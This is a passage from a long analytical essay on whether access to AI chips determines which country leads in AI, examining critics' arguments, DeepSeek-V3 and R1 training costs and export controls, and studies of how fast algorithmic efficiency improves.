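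His position is therefore milder than it sounds. It implies that a rival with fewer chips might discover the next approach, but once others learn of it, the country with more chips can build a larger version. His prediction would be wrong if a system trained with a hundred times the compute of 2025's models transformed what AI can do without any new idea.

Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs, goes further in rejecting language models. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he treated them as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He wants to build "world models", which predict how a scene will change, including in response to the system's own actions, and can use those predictions to plan. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he says a child takes in roughly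 as much visual data in its first four years as the text on the internet contains, about 10¹⁴ bytes. The visual data shows the child how objects fall and collide, which text describes only indirectly. His evidence against language models is that there are still no fully self-driving cars or domestic robots.

LeCun's public arguments are about the kind of data and the method, and they include no estimate of how much compute the resulting system would need. Some early results seem to require little compute. *UniJEPA* (2026) describes a world model that follows his general design, predicting an abstract summary of a scene instead of every pixel. It reports that a version with 15 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. But a language model of that size also takes little compute to train, and frontier models are many thousands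 of times larger, so the result doesn't show how much compute a human-level version would need.

There are signs that world models will also need a great deal of compute. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) announces a world model that differs in design from LeCun's and generates images, video and 3D scenes. World Labs says that the model's performance improves with more training compute and expects this to continue. LeCun's own company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, and Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* lists compute among the costs the money is meant to cover. LeCun could be right about language models, and chips could still matter just as much. Capable household robots that run mainly on language models would count against his view of the method. For the compute argument, a scaling curve for world models would be more useful evidence,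 because it would show how steeply their compute needs rise with capability.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects language models to fall short of superintelligence however far developers scale them. He thinks someone will instead discover a learning method like that of the human cortex. He cites people as proof that such a method exists, because they invented farming, science and computers with a single brain design that no engineer adapted to each task.

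In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from an estimate that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its cells, each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. He thinks the top of that range is too high and treats 10¹⁴ operations a second as a very conservative upper bound for AGI. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second.

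Byrnes thinks that roughly one such gaming card could be enough to train the system as well as run it. A brain that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 10²³ in 30 years. One card would take about 36 years to match that, but 400 cards could do it in about a month if the work divided perfectly among them. Export controls can't stop a determined state from getting that many gaming cards.

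The estimate is weakest in the step from counting signals to choosing hardware. A critic replies that few synapses are active at any moment, and that graphics processors handle such scattered activity very differently from a brain. Memory is also a problem, since storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, more than 4,000 times the 24 gigabytes on the card. Byrnes's figure therefore requires an algorithm that needs much less storage than the synapses that run it in people. Such an algorithm may exist, but nobody has built it, and knowing how much computation the brain does isn't enough to predict when anyone will.

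Byrnes's view of language models is easier to test. He says they will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If one did, developers would have reached something close to AGI by scaling the current approach, and the search for a method that needs less compute would matter less to who reaches AGI first.

### Power, memory, money, data and people

The remaining objection is that another input is now scarcer than chips. This weakens the compute argument only if a lab with all the chips it wanted would still run short of that input.

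Electricity limits the supply of working compute, as the American queues for grid connections show. At Dean's figure of about 1 kilowatt each, a million H100-equivalents need about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A lab without that power could have plenty of chips and still be short of compute. The same shortage would slow the growth of American compute and narrow the gap with China, even if efforts to deny China chips worked perfectly. China has spare grid capacity, but can make little use of it for compute until it has more chips.

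Memory chips affect supply at an earlier stage. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data fast enough, or much of its processing power goes unused. Barnett notes that only a handful of suppliers make this memory and the machines that print the most advanced circuits. A memory shortage would therefore reduce the number of useful AI chips and give the countries that host those suppliers another way to restrict a rival's compute. This makes memory a poor example of an input that matters instead of compute.

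American labs can buy more chips if they have the money, so funding may be what limits them. Export controls keep a Chinese company with the same money from freely buying the best chips, so some of any extra funding would go toward higher prices for smuggled chips or toward less efficient domestic ones.

Data would remain a limit even with unlimited chips. Language models first learn from enormous amounts of text, and Sutskever points out that the supply is finite. Reinforcement learning offers a way around this limit, but it uses a great deal of compute because each long attempt at a problem teaches the model relatively little. A shortage of text therefore increases the demand for chips in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

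This substitution works less well where results are hard to score, as in business judgement or scientific taste. Developers then need either records of skilled work, which may not exist, or people to design suitable tasks. Sutskever expects future systems to learn much of this on the job, as a new employee does. If he is right, labs would need access to customers and workplaces as well as chips to run the systems while they learn.

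Talent and ideas could also be the constraint when chips are plentiful. Barnett thinks that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, and Sutskever has remarked that there are more companies than ideas. A leading lab with more chips than good experiments to run on them would gain more from hiring better researchers than from adding chips. But talent gives neither side an obvious advantage, since Anthropic itself describes the Chinese labs' researchers as world-class. The scale of American companies' spending on computing clusters also suggests they think chips still hold them back, although much of that compute serves customers.

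### Which arguments would defeat the compute case

If Byrnes is right that a few hundred gaming cards would be enough to build AGI, compute would not decide who can build it, and even a strict export policy would leave a rival with far more than it needed. His estimate is too speculative to treat as the likely outcome, but it deserves some weight because such a breakthrough could arrive with little warning. Sutskever's and LeCun's views would weaken the case for compute less. A new approach that still improves with scale could change which lab leads for a time, but the advantage could then return to whoever has more chips.

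A true plateau would also mean that more compute no longer produces better models, although chips would still limit how many copies each country could run. The results of 2026 are strong evidence against a plateau. The evidence that compute requirements are falling is much stronger, but it only limits the argument, because a shortage of compute would still delay progress even if it couldn't prevent it.

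Electricity and memory mostly determine how much compute a country can obtain and use. A shortage of data or ideas could replace compute as the binding constraint only if it held the leading labs back more than a shortage of compute did. For now, labs often respond to data shortages by using more compute, and there is no clear sign that frontier researchers have more chips than they can use.

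## What DeepSeek's low-cost training showed

DeepSeek is the sceptics' usual example. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in DeepSeek's own tests, and reported that the final training run had cost $5.576 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. The $5.576 million covers only a small part of what DeepSeek needed, though many people took it to be the price of building a frontier model.

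### What the $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that training V3 cost $5.576 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 57 days on the company's cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The main stage, in which V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), took 2.664 million of those hours. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and final adjustments took 5,000.

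The numbers are consistent with each other. Combined with DeepSeek's later figure for operations per token, they imply that each chip did about 390 trillion useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision, which is plausible for a well-run cluster.

The figure is therefore an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful run. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and trial runs, and it also leaves out salaries. In one of the excluded tests, DeepSeek tried 8-bit arithmetic on two smaller models before using it in V3, training each on about a trillion tokens. If the chips worked at the same rate as in V3's training, one run of the larger test model would take about 110,000 chip-hours. Comparing two kinds of arithmetic takes at least two runs, so checking this one method may have cost about 8% as much as the final run.

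The cost of R1 needs similar care. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company puts it at 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent. Most of that went on R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program scored them. Training then made the better answers in each group more likely, using this formula:

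**advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation**

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Because the answers are compared with each other, the lab doesn't need to train a second network to predict how well the model should do. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during this training, and its score on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

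The $294,000 covers only the training that turned a finished V3 into R1, and it excludes preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older A100 chips. V3's cost figure also seems incomplete. V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, but the figure includes only 5,000 chip-hours for final adjustments, too few to plausibly include training that model. R1 was also built when developers were only beginning to scale up reinforcement learning. Its reinforcement learning stage took about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's training, whereas American firms now reportedly devote more than half of their compute to such techniques.

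### The comparison with Llama

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient comparison because Meta published its training figures and released the model only five months before V3. Meta trained it on up to 16,000 H100s, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours with V3's total. The table's figures for operations and memory come from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek's own engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues.

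| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the model | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training operations per token | 250 billion | 2,448 billion |
| Chip-hours for the final run | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) |
| Chips in the training cluster | 2,048 | up to 16,000 |
| Memory for each token of past text | 70 kilobytes | 516 kilobytes |

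Training Llama took 11 times as many chip-hours as training V3, but V3 performed better in DeepSeek's tests. At $2 per chip-hour, Llama's final training run would have cost about $62 million.

Five months of ordinary progress can't explain a gap that large. Even at Amodei's guess of a fourfold improvement each year, methods would have improved only by a factor of about 1.8 between the two releases. The main reason for the gap is that Meta chose a design that uses every parameter for every token. The alternative that DeepSeek chose already existed. Google had used it for translation in 2020, and the French company Mistral released a language model with it in December 2023. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes from this history that V3's architecture was not a sudden development.

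How efficient V3 looks therefore depends heavily on which model it is compared with. It needed about a tenth as many operations per token as Llama, but about 63% as many as Qwen 72B, a smaller Chinese model that, like Llama, uses all its parameters for each token. A comparison with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be more useful, but OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the training compute for those models.

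### Where the savings came from

V3's largest saving in training came from its mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one shared expert that handles every token. For each token, the layer scores how well each of the 256 suits it, runs only the eight with the highest scores and the shared one, and combines their outputs. If a few experts received most of the tokens, the chips holding the others would sit idle, so DeepSeek slightly lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones during training.

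Training takes roughly six operations per token for each active parameter. That gives 222 billion operations per token for V3's 37 billion active parameters, close to DeepSeek's figure of 250 billion, and 2,430 billion for Llama's 405 billion, close to Llama's figure. The same design saves compute at inference, because the model still runs only 37 billion parameters per token. It doesn't reduce the memory needed to hold the model. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold.

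**Multi-head latent attention** mainly helps with inference. To write each token, a model reads stored information about all the text so far. In a long conversation, this store can outgrow the chip's memory, and fetching it takes longer than the arithmetic, so the processor sits idle. V3 learned during training to compress the information about each token into one short list of numbers, and it stores only that list. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the store takes about 7 gigabytes, against 52 for Llama, so the same memory can serve about seven times as many long conversations. This also makes reinforcement learning cheaper, because the model has to write many answers during that training.

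DeepSeek saved training time by using 8-bit arithmetic, where labs had usually used 16-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers halves the memory they occupy and can in theory double the speed. But 8 bits can distinguish at most 256 values, so if one number in a large group is far bigger than the rest, a scale wide enough to include it rounds the small ones too coarsely. To reduce these errors, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, added up results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16-bit format. In its tests, the model's training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

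Using shorter numbers makes each operation faster without changing how many are needed, so the benefit should appear in the chip-hours. But V3's advantage over Llama is 11-fold in chip-hours and about 10-fold in operations. If the two models were trained on similar amounts of text, V3 gained little extra speed overall. A mixture of experts requires a lot of communication between chips, which may have cancelled most of the benefit of the shorter numbers.

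DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the token after the next one. This extra prediction is right 80% to 90% of the time, which lets the model generate text 1.8 times as fast. Later models have stayed cheap to run. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reports that running benchmark tests on V4-Flash costs less than a hundredth as much as running them on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

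### How DeepSeek could buy the H800

DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the American export controls were supposed to block. The October 2022 rules restricted chips based on how fast they exchange data with other chips, because training spreads a model over many chips that constantly pass results to each other. Nvidia cut that speed on its H100 from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. According to *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, the H800 otherwise matches the H100's performance. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the commentary, blames "specification errors" in the rules.

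RAND says the Commerce Department recognised the mistake within a month but did not ban the H800 until October 2023. By then, according to CSIS, Chinese firms had acquired about 390 times as many A800s and H800s as V3's cluster contained.

Because of the slower connection, moving data between servers would have taken about as long as the computation itself, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that does both at once. They also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers and set aside part of every chip to manage the data transfers. These measures took skilled work and some processing power, but they let DeepSeek's chips do nearly everything an H100 could.

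RAND argues that if Commerce had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which has 6.7 times less processing power. The 57-day run would have taken more than a year on 2,048 of those chips. DeepSeek could have kept to its schedule with about 13,700 of them, if it could have bought and connected that many. V3 therefore shows what a capable lab could do under a faulty rule, but leaves open how the same lab would have fared under one that worked.

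### The chips behind the final run

DeepSeek had far more hardware than the 2,048 chips it used for V3. Before the export controls, it had assembled what RAND calls Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s. In January 2025 Amodei repeated a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, though he said he could not confirm it. If the report is right, the whole stock could have supplied the chip-hours for V3's final run in 56 hours. At the implied price of $20,000 a chip, buying the 2,048 chips would have cost about $40 million, seven times the headline figure.

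A lab with that much hardware could run many experiments before choosing what to put into V3. RAND suggests that DeepSeek's efficiency "may stem" from its early access to compute. That is plausible, since the company used its A100s to prepare for R1, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many experiments it ran or how much they contributed to its efficiency.

The 50,000 figure also fits badly with what DeepSeek's engineers wrote about the V3 cluster. Zhao and colleagues write that the network they designed could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. Either the figure is too high, or much of the stock was chips that DeepSeek couldn't easily combine for one training run.

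According to RAND, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named "the embargo on high-end chips" as the company's main constraint. DeepSeek's engineers made the same point in passing in a paper about hardware design. Their remark supports his claim, which might otherwise be discounted because a founder may find it convenient to blame a foreign government. DeepSeek thus regards compute as its binding constraint, even though people cite the company to show that chips don't matter much.

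### Two readings of a cheap model

One reading of V3 is that good engineering can replace chips. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice* reports a rough estimate by Lee Kai-fu, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, that DeepSeek's models trail American ones by about 10% in capability at 5% to 10% of the cost. He credits the engineering habits of High-Flyer, the quantitative investment firm that spun off DeepSeek in 2023. If capability means test scores, this would be impressive, because under the equation Mertens and colleagues fitted, using a tenth of the compute with the same methods would lower a score of 50% to 31%.

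According to RAND, costs were falling anyway, because better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months over 12 years. At that rate, matching GPT-4 in December 2024 should have taken about a sixth of the compute it took in March 2023. This is hard to check because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training compute.

Amodei made a similar comparison with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Allowing for a year's progress and for V3 being somewhat weaker, he reckoned that V3 would be on trend if it cost one-eighth as much as year-old American models. Eight times V3's cost is $45 million, which is within the range he gave for Claude. But he gave no exact figure for Claude, and the allowance for V3's weakness was his own guess. The estimates Barnett cites for how fast compute requirements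 fall also range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so almost any plausible cost for V3 would have fit at least one of them.

The second reading is still more likely to be right about the size of the saving, since the best-known comparison, with Llama, exaggerates it. But it is less informative about who can produce such savings. DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals, yet it was the first to show that 8-bit training works on a very large model, and it published its methods for others to use. It therefore contributed to the trend as well as following it.

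Some people also argue that the controls made DeepSeek more inventive. RAND replies that if scarcity produced better ideas, small start-ups would lead the field. But a shortage can push a lab to be more efficient while still leaving it worse off overall. DeepSeek's software for hiding slow connections is a clear case of invention under pressure, but it mainly recovered speed that the H800 had lost, and a lab with H100s would have needed it less. The mixture of experts and the compressed memory save compute on any chip, so DeepSeek had reasons to want them even without controls.

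V3 shows that in late 2024 a lab that already had the methods and the people could train a model close to the American frontier with about 2,000 H800 chips, so reaching that level did not require a giant cluster. It also shows that restricting new sales does little at first to a lab with chips from before the ban, since DeepSeek published V3 more than a year after the H800 became illegal to export to China.

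One training run can't show how much better DeepSeek's model would have been with more chips. DeepSeek's success doesn't show that other labs could repeat it, either. People study DeepSeek because it succeeded, and a fair test would include Chinese labs that had similar hardware but fell behind. The cost of a final run also can't show whether a lab needs large experiments to find methods like DeepSeek's.

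A single training run is also the part of AI development that a chip shortage affects least. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares a country's compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or supply a large market. Heim also expected the shortage to affect training more as runs grew. Matching a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which would need more power and more connections and have more ways to fail. DeepSeek's engineers overcame the H800's slow links in a cluster of 2,048 chips, which is much easier than making 300,000 weaker chips work together.

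## Whether algorithmic gains themselves depend on compute

A lab can make up for a shortage of chips with better methods only if it can find and benefit from those methods without many chips. Finding a method may take experiments that need more compute than a small lab has. Or a method may take little compute to find but save little of it until someone trains a very large model with that method.

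Researchers measure an algorithmic improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Suppose a newly published method has a gain of 2 in a training run of 10²⁴ operations and a gain of 6 in a run of 10²⁵. A follower with only enough compute for the smaller run gets a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁴ operations with the old method. A leader with enough for the larger run gets one that would have taken 6 × 10²⁵. The leader's tenfold advantage in compute is now equivalent to a thirtyfold advantage under the old method. If the gain were 2 at both sizes, the advantage would stay tenfold.

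### How fast methods have improved

Most later work starts from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others. They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the period. Their figure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a study of the falling cost of open models that also puts the gain at about threefold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

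Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a higher rate. They used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to combine 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. They then fitted this equation:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here *k* is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of its methods and data. They estimated *k* by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, across three generations of its Llama family, and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Among the models with the best methods for their time, whatever their size, it fell by a factor of about 9 a year.

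A small error in *k* changes the answer a lot. Taken separately, the three Llama generations give savings of 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold a year, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. The equation also assumes that better methods raise *b* and don't change *k*. A method whose benefit grows with scale would raise *k*, and Ho and colleagues say they don't have enough data to test for that.

On their scale, the best models improved by 0.55 a year. If methods contributed 0.297 of that, they account for slightly more than half of the progress and compute for the rest. But because *k* is uncertain, methods could have contributed anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the total.

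In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. This includes post-training, when developers refine a model with methods such as reinforcement learning. Labs publish too little about post-training for anyone to measure its progress well. Ho also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism of his 2024 paper. The paper assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, and dropping that assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

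### Why catching up looks faster

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated much higher rates. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher took a dozen levels on a combined test score and measured how quickly the minimum training compute used to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction was 16-fold a year and the weighted average was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

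Estimates for individual capability levels ranged from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold saving, often based on only a handful of models. A critic of the post argued that two notoriously inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had inflated the result. Scher removed them and got a median of 16 and an average of 44, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic's other doubts are harder to answer. Developers may have tuned newer models to the tests, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute when they run. Even so, the critic forecast a 13-fold saving over the following year for the level that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached in September 2025, and Scher thought that quite likely.

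A lab that is catching up has an easier job than the lab that got there first, because it knows that the level is reachable and often knows roughly how to reach it. It can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. The leader can't do this, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to produce the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

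The two rates also come from comparing different models. Scher's method compares the first model to reach a given level with the most efficient later model to reach it, and the first model's developer may have used extra compute to get there sooner. Mertens and colleagues found a similar pattern away from the frontier. Between late 2022 and early 2025, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.

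| Source | What it measures | Saving in a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Progress among the most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Progress among the most efficient models | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Ho's overall guess for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
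| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | none given |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 57-fold | none given |
| Scher, overall forecast | Catching up over the following year | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The ranges overlap too much for the table to show whether the frontier rate is 3 or 10. The difference between leading and following is better supported because there are clear reasons for it. The faster rates help estimate when a rival will reach a capability that already exists, but they are much less useful for judging whether it can overtake the leader. Catching up would probably slow down if leading labs managed to stop distillation.

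### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find the source of the 22,000-fold saving. They took a small modern transformer and removed one improvement at a time, such as its method for representing word order or the procedure that adjusts its internal numbers. After each removal, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements each reduced compute by less than a factor of 2.

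The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate effects gives a modern transformer 21.7 times the efficiency of an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. Even after including published estimates for better data, tokenization (how text is split into units) and mixture-of-experts designs, Gundlach and colleagues could explain only about a 76-fold gain, which is 290 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

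They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a factor of 77. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grows with scale. By contrast, a transformer without four of the refinements made since 2017 improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one.

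Gundlach and colleagues identified one other change that helps more at larger scales. A widely cited 2020 formula for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text gave too little to text, and a 2022 study known as Chinchilla corrected it. The error wastes little compute in small training runs but more in large ones.

Extending these trends to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives:

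**352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla correction) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400**

On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, which is about 2.1-fold a year. Labs that stayed small gained far less. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of better methods may have reduced the compute needed by only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to a decade of better hardware.

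The weak point is how far the conclusion extrapolates beyond the experiments. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM tests stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the trend has to hold for another five orders of magnitude. An earlier version of the paper gave a rate of 2.23-fold a year, which over 11 years compounds to about twice the total in the revised version. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as transformers. The broad finding is more secure than the 88% figure, because the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement by 25% either way.

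Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached a similar view from different evidence. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps large models a lot but helps small ones little or even harms them. From the results in the original transformer paper, they estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50. In one comparison, the best earlier translation model had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, and a transformer that matched it took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, about 23 times fewer.

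They also trained small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 at two sizes. Three compute-independent advances gave a combined gain of 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and had little net effect on the larger one. This fits their theory, but the models were too small to show the large benefits it predicts. Josephson, a co-author, suggests that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of all historical gains, but he gives no calculation.

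The two teams disagree about whether the gain from mixture of experts, the design behind DeepSeek's largest saving, grows with scale. Sanderson and colleagues class it as compute-dependent, with a gain of about 7, while Gundlach and colleagues assume a gain of 2 at every scale. A commenter on the announcement of MIT's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that the published comparisons understate the benefit because each design wasn't trained on the amount of text that suits it. If the gain does grow with scale, a larger share of recent progress depends on compute than the MIT figures suggest.

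### Gains from better data

Neither team tested the effect of better training data, which may be the larger source of progress. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public text collections from the same years. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Making both changes cut it about 15-fold over the six years (1.57-fold a year), far less than the 44-fold product of the separate reductions.

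This could help a lab with few chips, since filtering web pages takes much less compute than training a frontier model, but Patel and Han suspect that the benefit shrinks with scale. A small model can absorb only a little text, so its developer has to choose that text carefully, while a large model can also learn from mediocre text and has too little to learn from if the filtering is too strict. They think their figures understate the value of better recipes in large models, because many recipe changes are meant to prevent failures in big training runs that small experiments rarely reveal.

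Some of the best data also takes compute to make. Developers now use existing models to write or rework much of their training text. Reinforcement learning depends on existing models too. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that it became practical only when language models were good enough to succeed at some tasks, because a model that always fails gets no reward to learn from. Ho similarly thinks that training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste. Even if such ideas need few chips themselves, they work only on models that took many chips to train.

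GPT-5 is good evidence that frontier progress doesn't always need larger training runs. OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. Better data and post-training can probably explain this improvement, while methods that help only in larger runs can't. OpenAI still needed compute for the research that led to GPT-5, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI's training runs to start growing again.

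### What separates one developer from another

In an MIT study of 809 models, Mertens and colleagues attributed 88% of GPT-4.5's performance to scale. This seems to conflict with the estimate that methods provide about half of frontier progress, but the two studies cover different models. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because nobody publishes how much compute they use while running, whereas the capability scale built by Ho and colleagues includes them. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models as a check, scale's share of frontier progress fell but remained the largest.

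Scale looks so dominant partly because the top model at the end of the study, GPT-4.5, was inefficient. Between Llama 2 70B, the best early model in the study, and GPT-4.5, the log-odds of the MMLU-Pro score rose by 2.5. Greater scale added 2.9, methods shared by all developers added 0.7, and company-specific methods added 0.3. Features particular to the two models subtracted 1.3, which means that GPT-4.5 did poorly for its size by OpenAI's own standards.

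Extra compute also seems to raise scores less among large models. In the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute added 0.47 to the log-odds of the score, compared with 1.10 in the 61 smaller ones. At the lower rate, ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to about 61%. The samples are small, and the compute figures for closed models are one website's estimates, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The main result, that scale drives progress at the frontier, held when Mertens and colleagues removed those estimates.

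The study's 7.5-fold gain from shared methods is about 3.5-fold a year. But the regression shows all of that gain by the middle period, which ended in June 2024, and none afterwards. This may be noise, or later improvements may have gone mainly into reasoning models, which the study leaves out.

Efficiency varied almost as much within companies as between them. After adjusting for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. Some of this variation comes from models built for special purposes, which may do badly on a general test. But if results are this hard to predict, a lab with the compute for more attempts has a better chance of producing an efficient model, which is another way that compute can lead to better methods.

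### What a discovery costs

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied how much compute it takes to find new methods. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. From the paper that introduced each one, he estimated how many operations the experiments took and how much hardware the researchers had.

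Many of the innovations required little compute. Nine of the 36 needed almost none, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so checking them didn't take a full training run. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many processors, required hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have found under a strict compute limit. Limiting experiments to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of them, and so would limiting hardware to eight H100s. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which already have enough chips for this kind of research.

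Among innovations that needed more than a trivial amount of computation, the number of operations used to develop each one grew 2.5-fold a year and the amount of hardware grew 2.1-fold, much faster than chips got cheaper. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will require hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A Chinese lab with 100,000 H100-equivalents could run 100 projects of that size at once, and a lab with the 1.7 million that OpenAI had in 2025 could run 1,700. On these figures, the Chinese lab could still test any particular idea despite a shortage of chips, but it would have to choose among its ideas much more carefully.

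Barnett's estimates are lower bounds on the compute researchers used. He counts only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed ideas, closed labs' secret methods, and most of the later tests of whether a method still helps in a large model. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have designed smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas sooner, so the published experiments may have used more compute than necessary.

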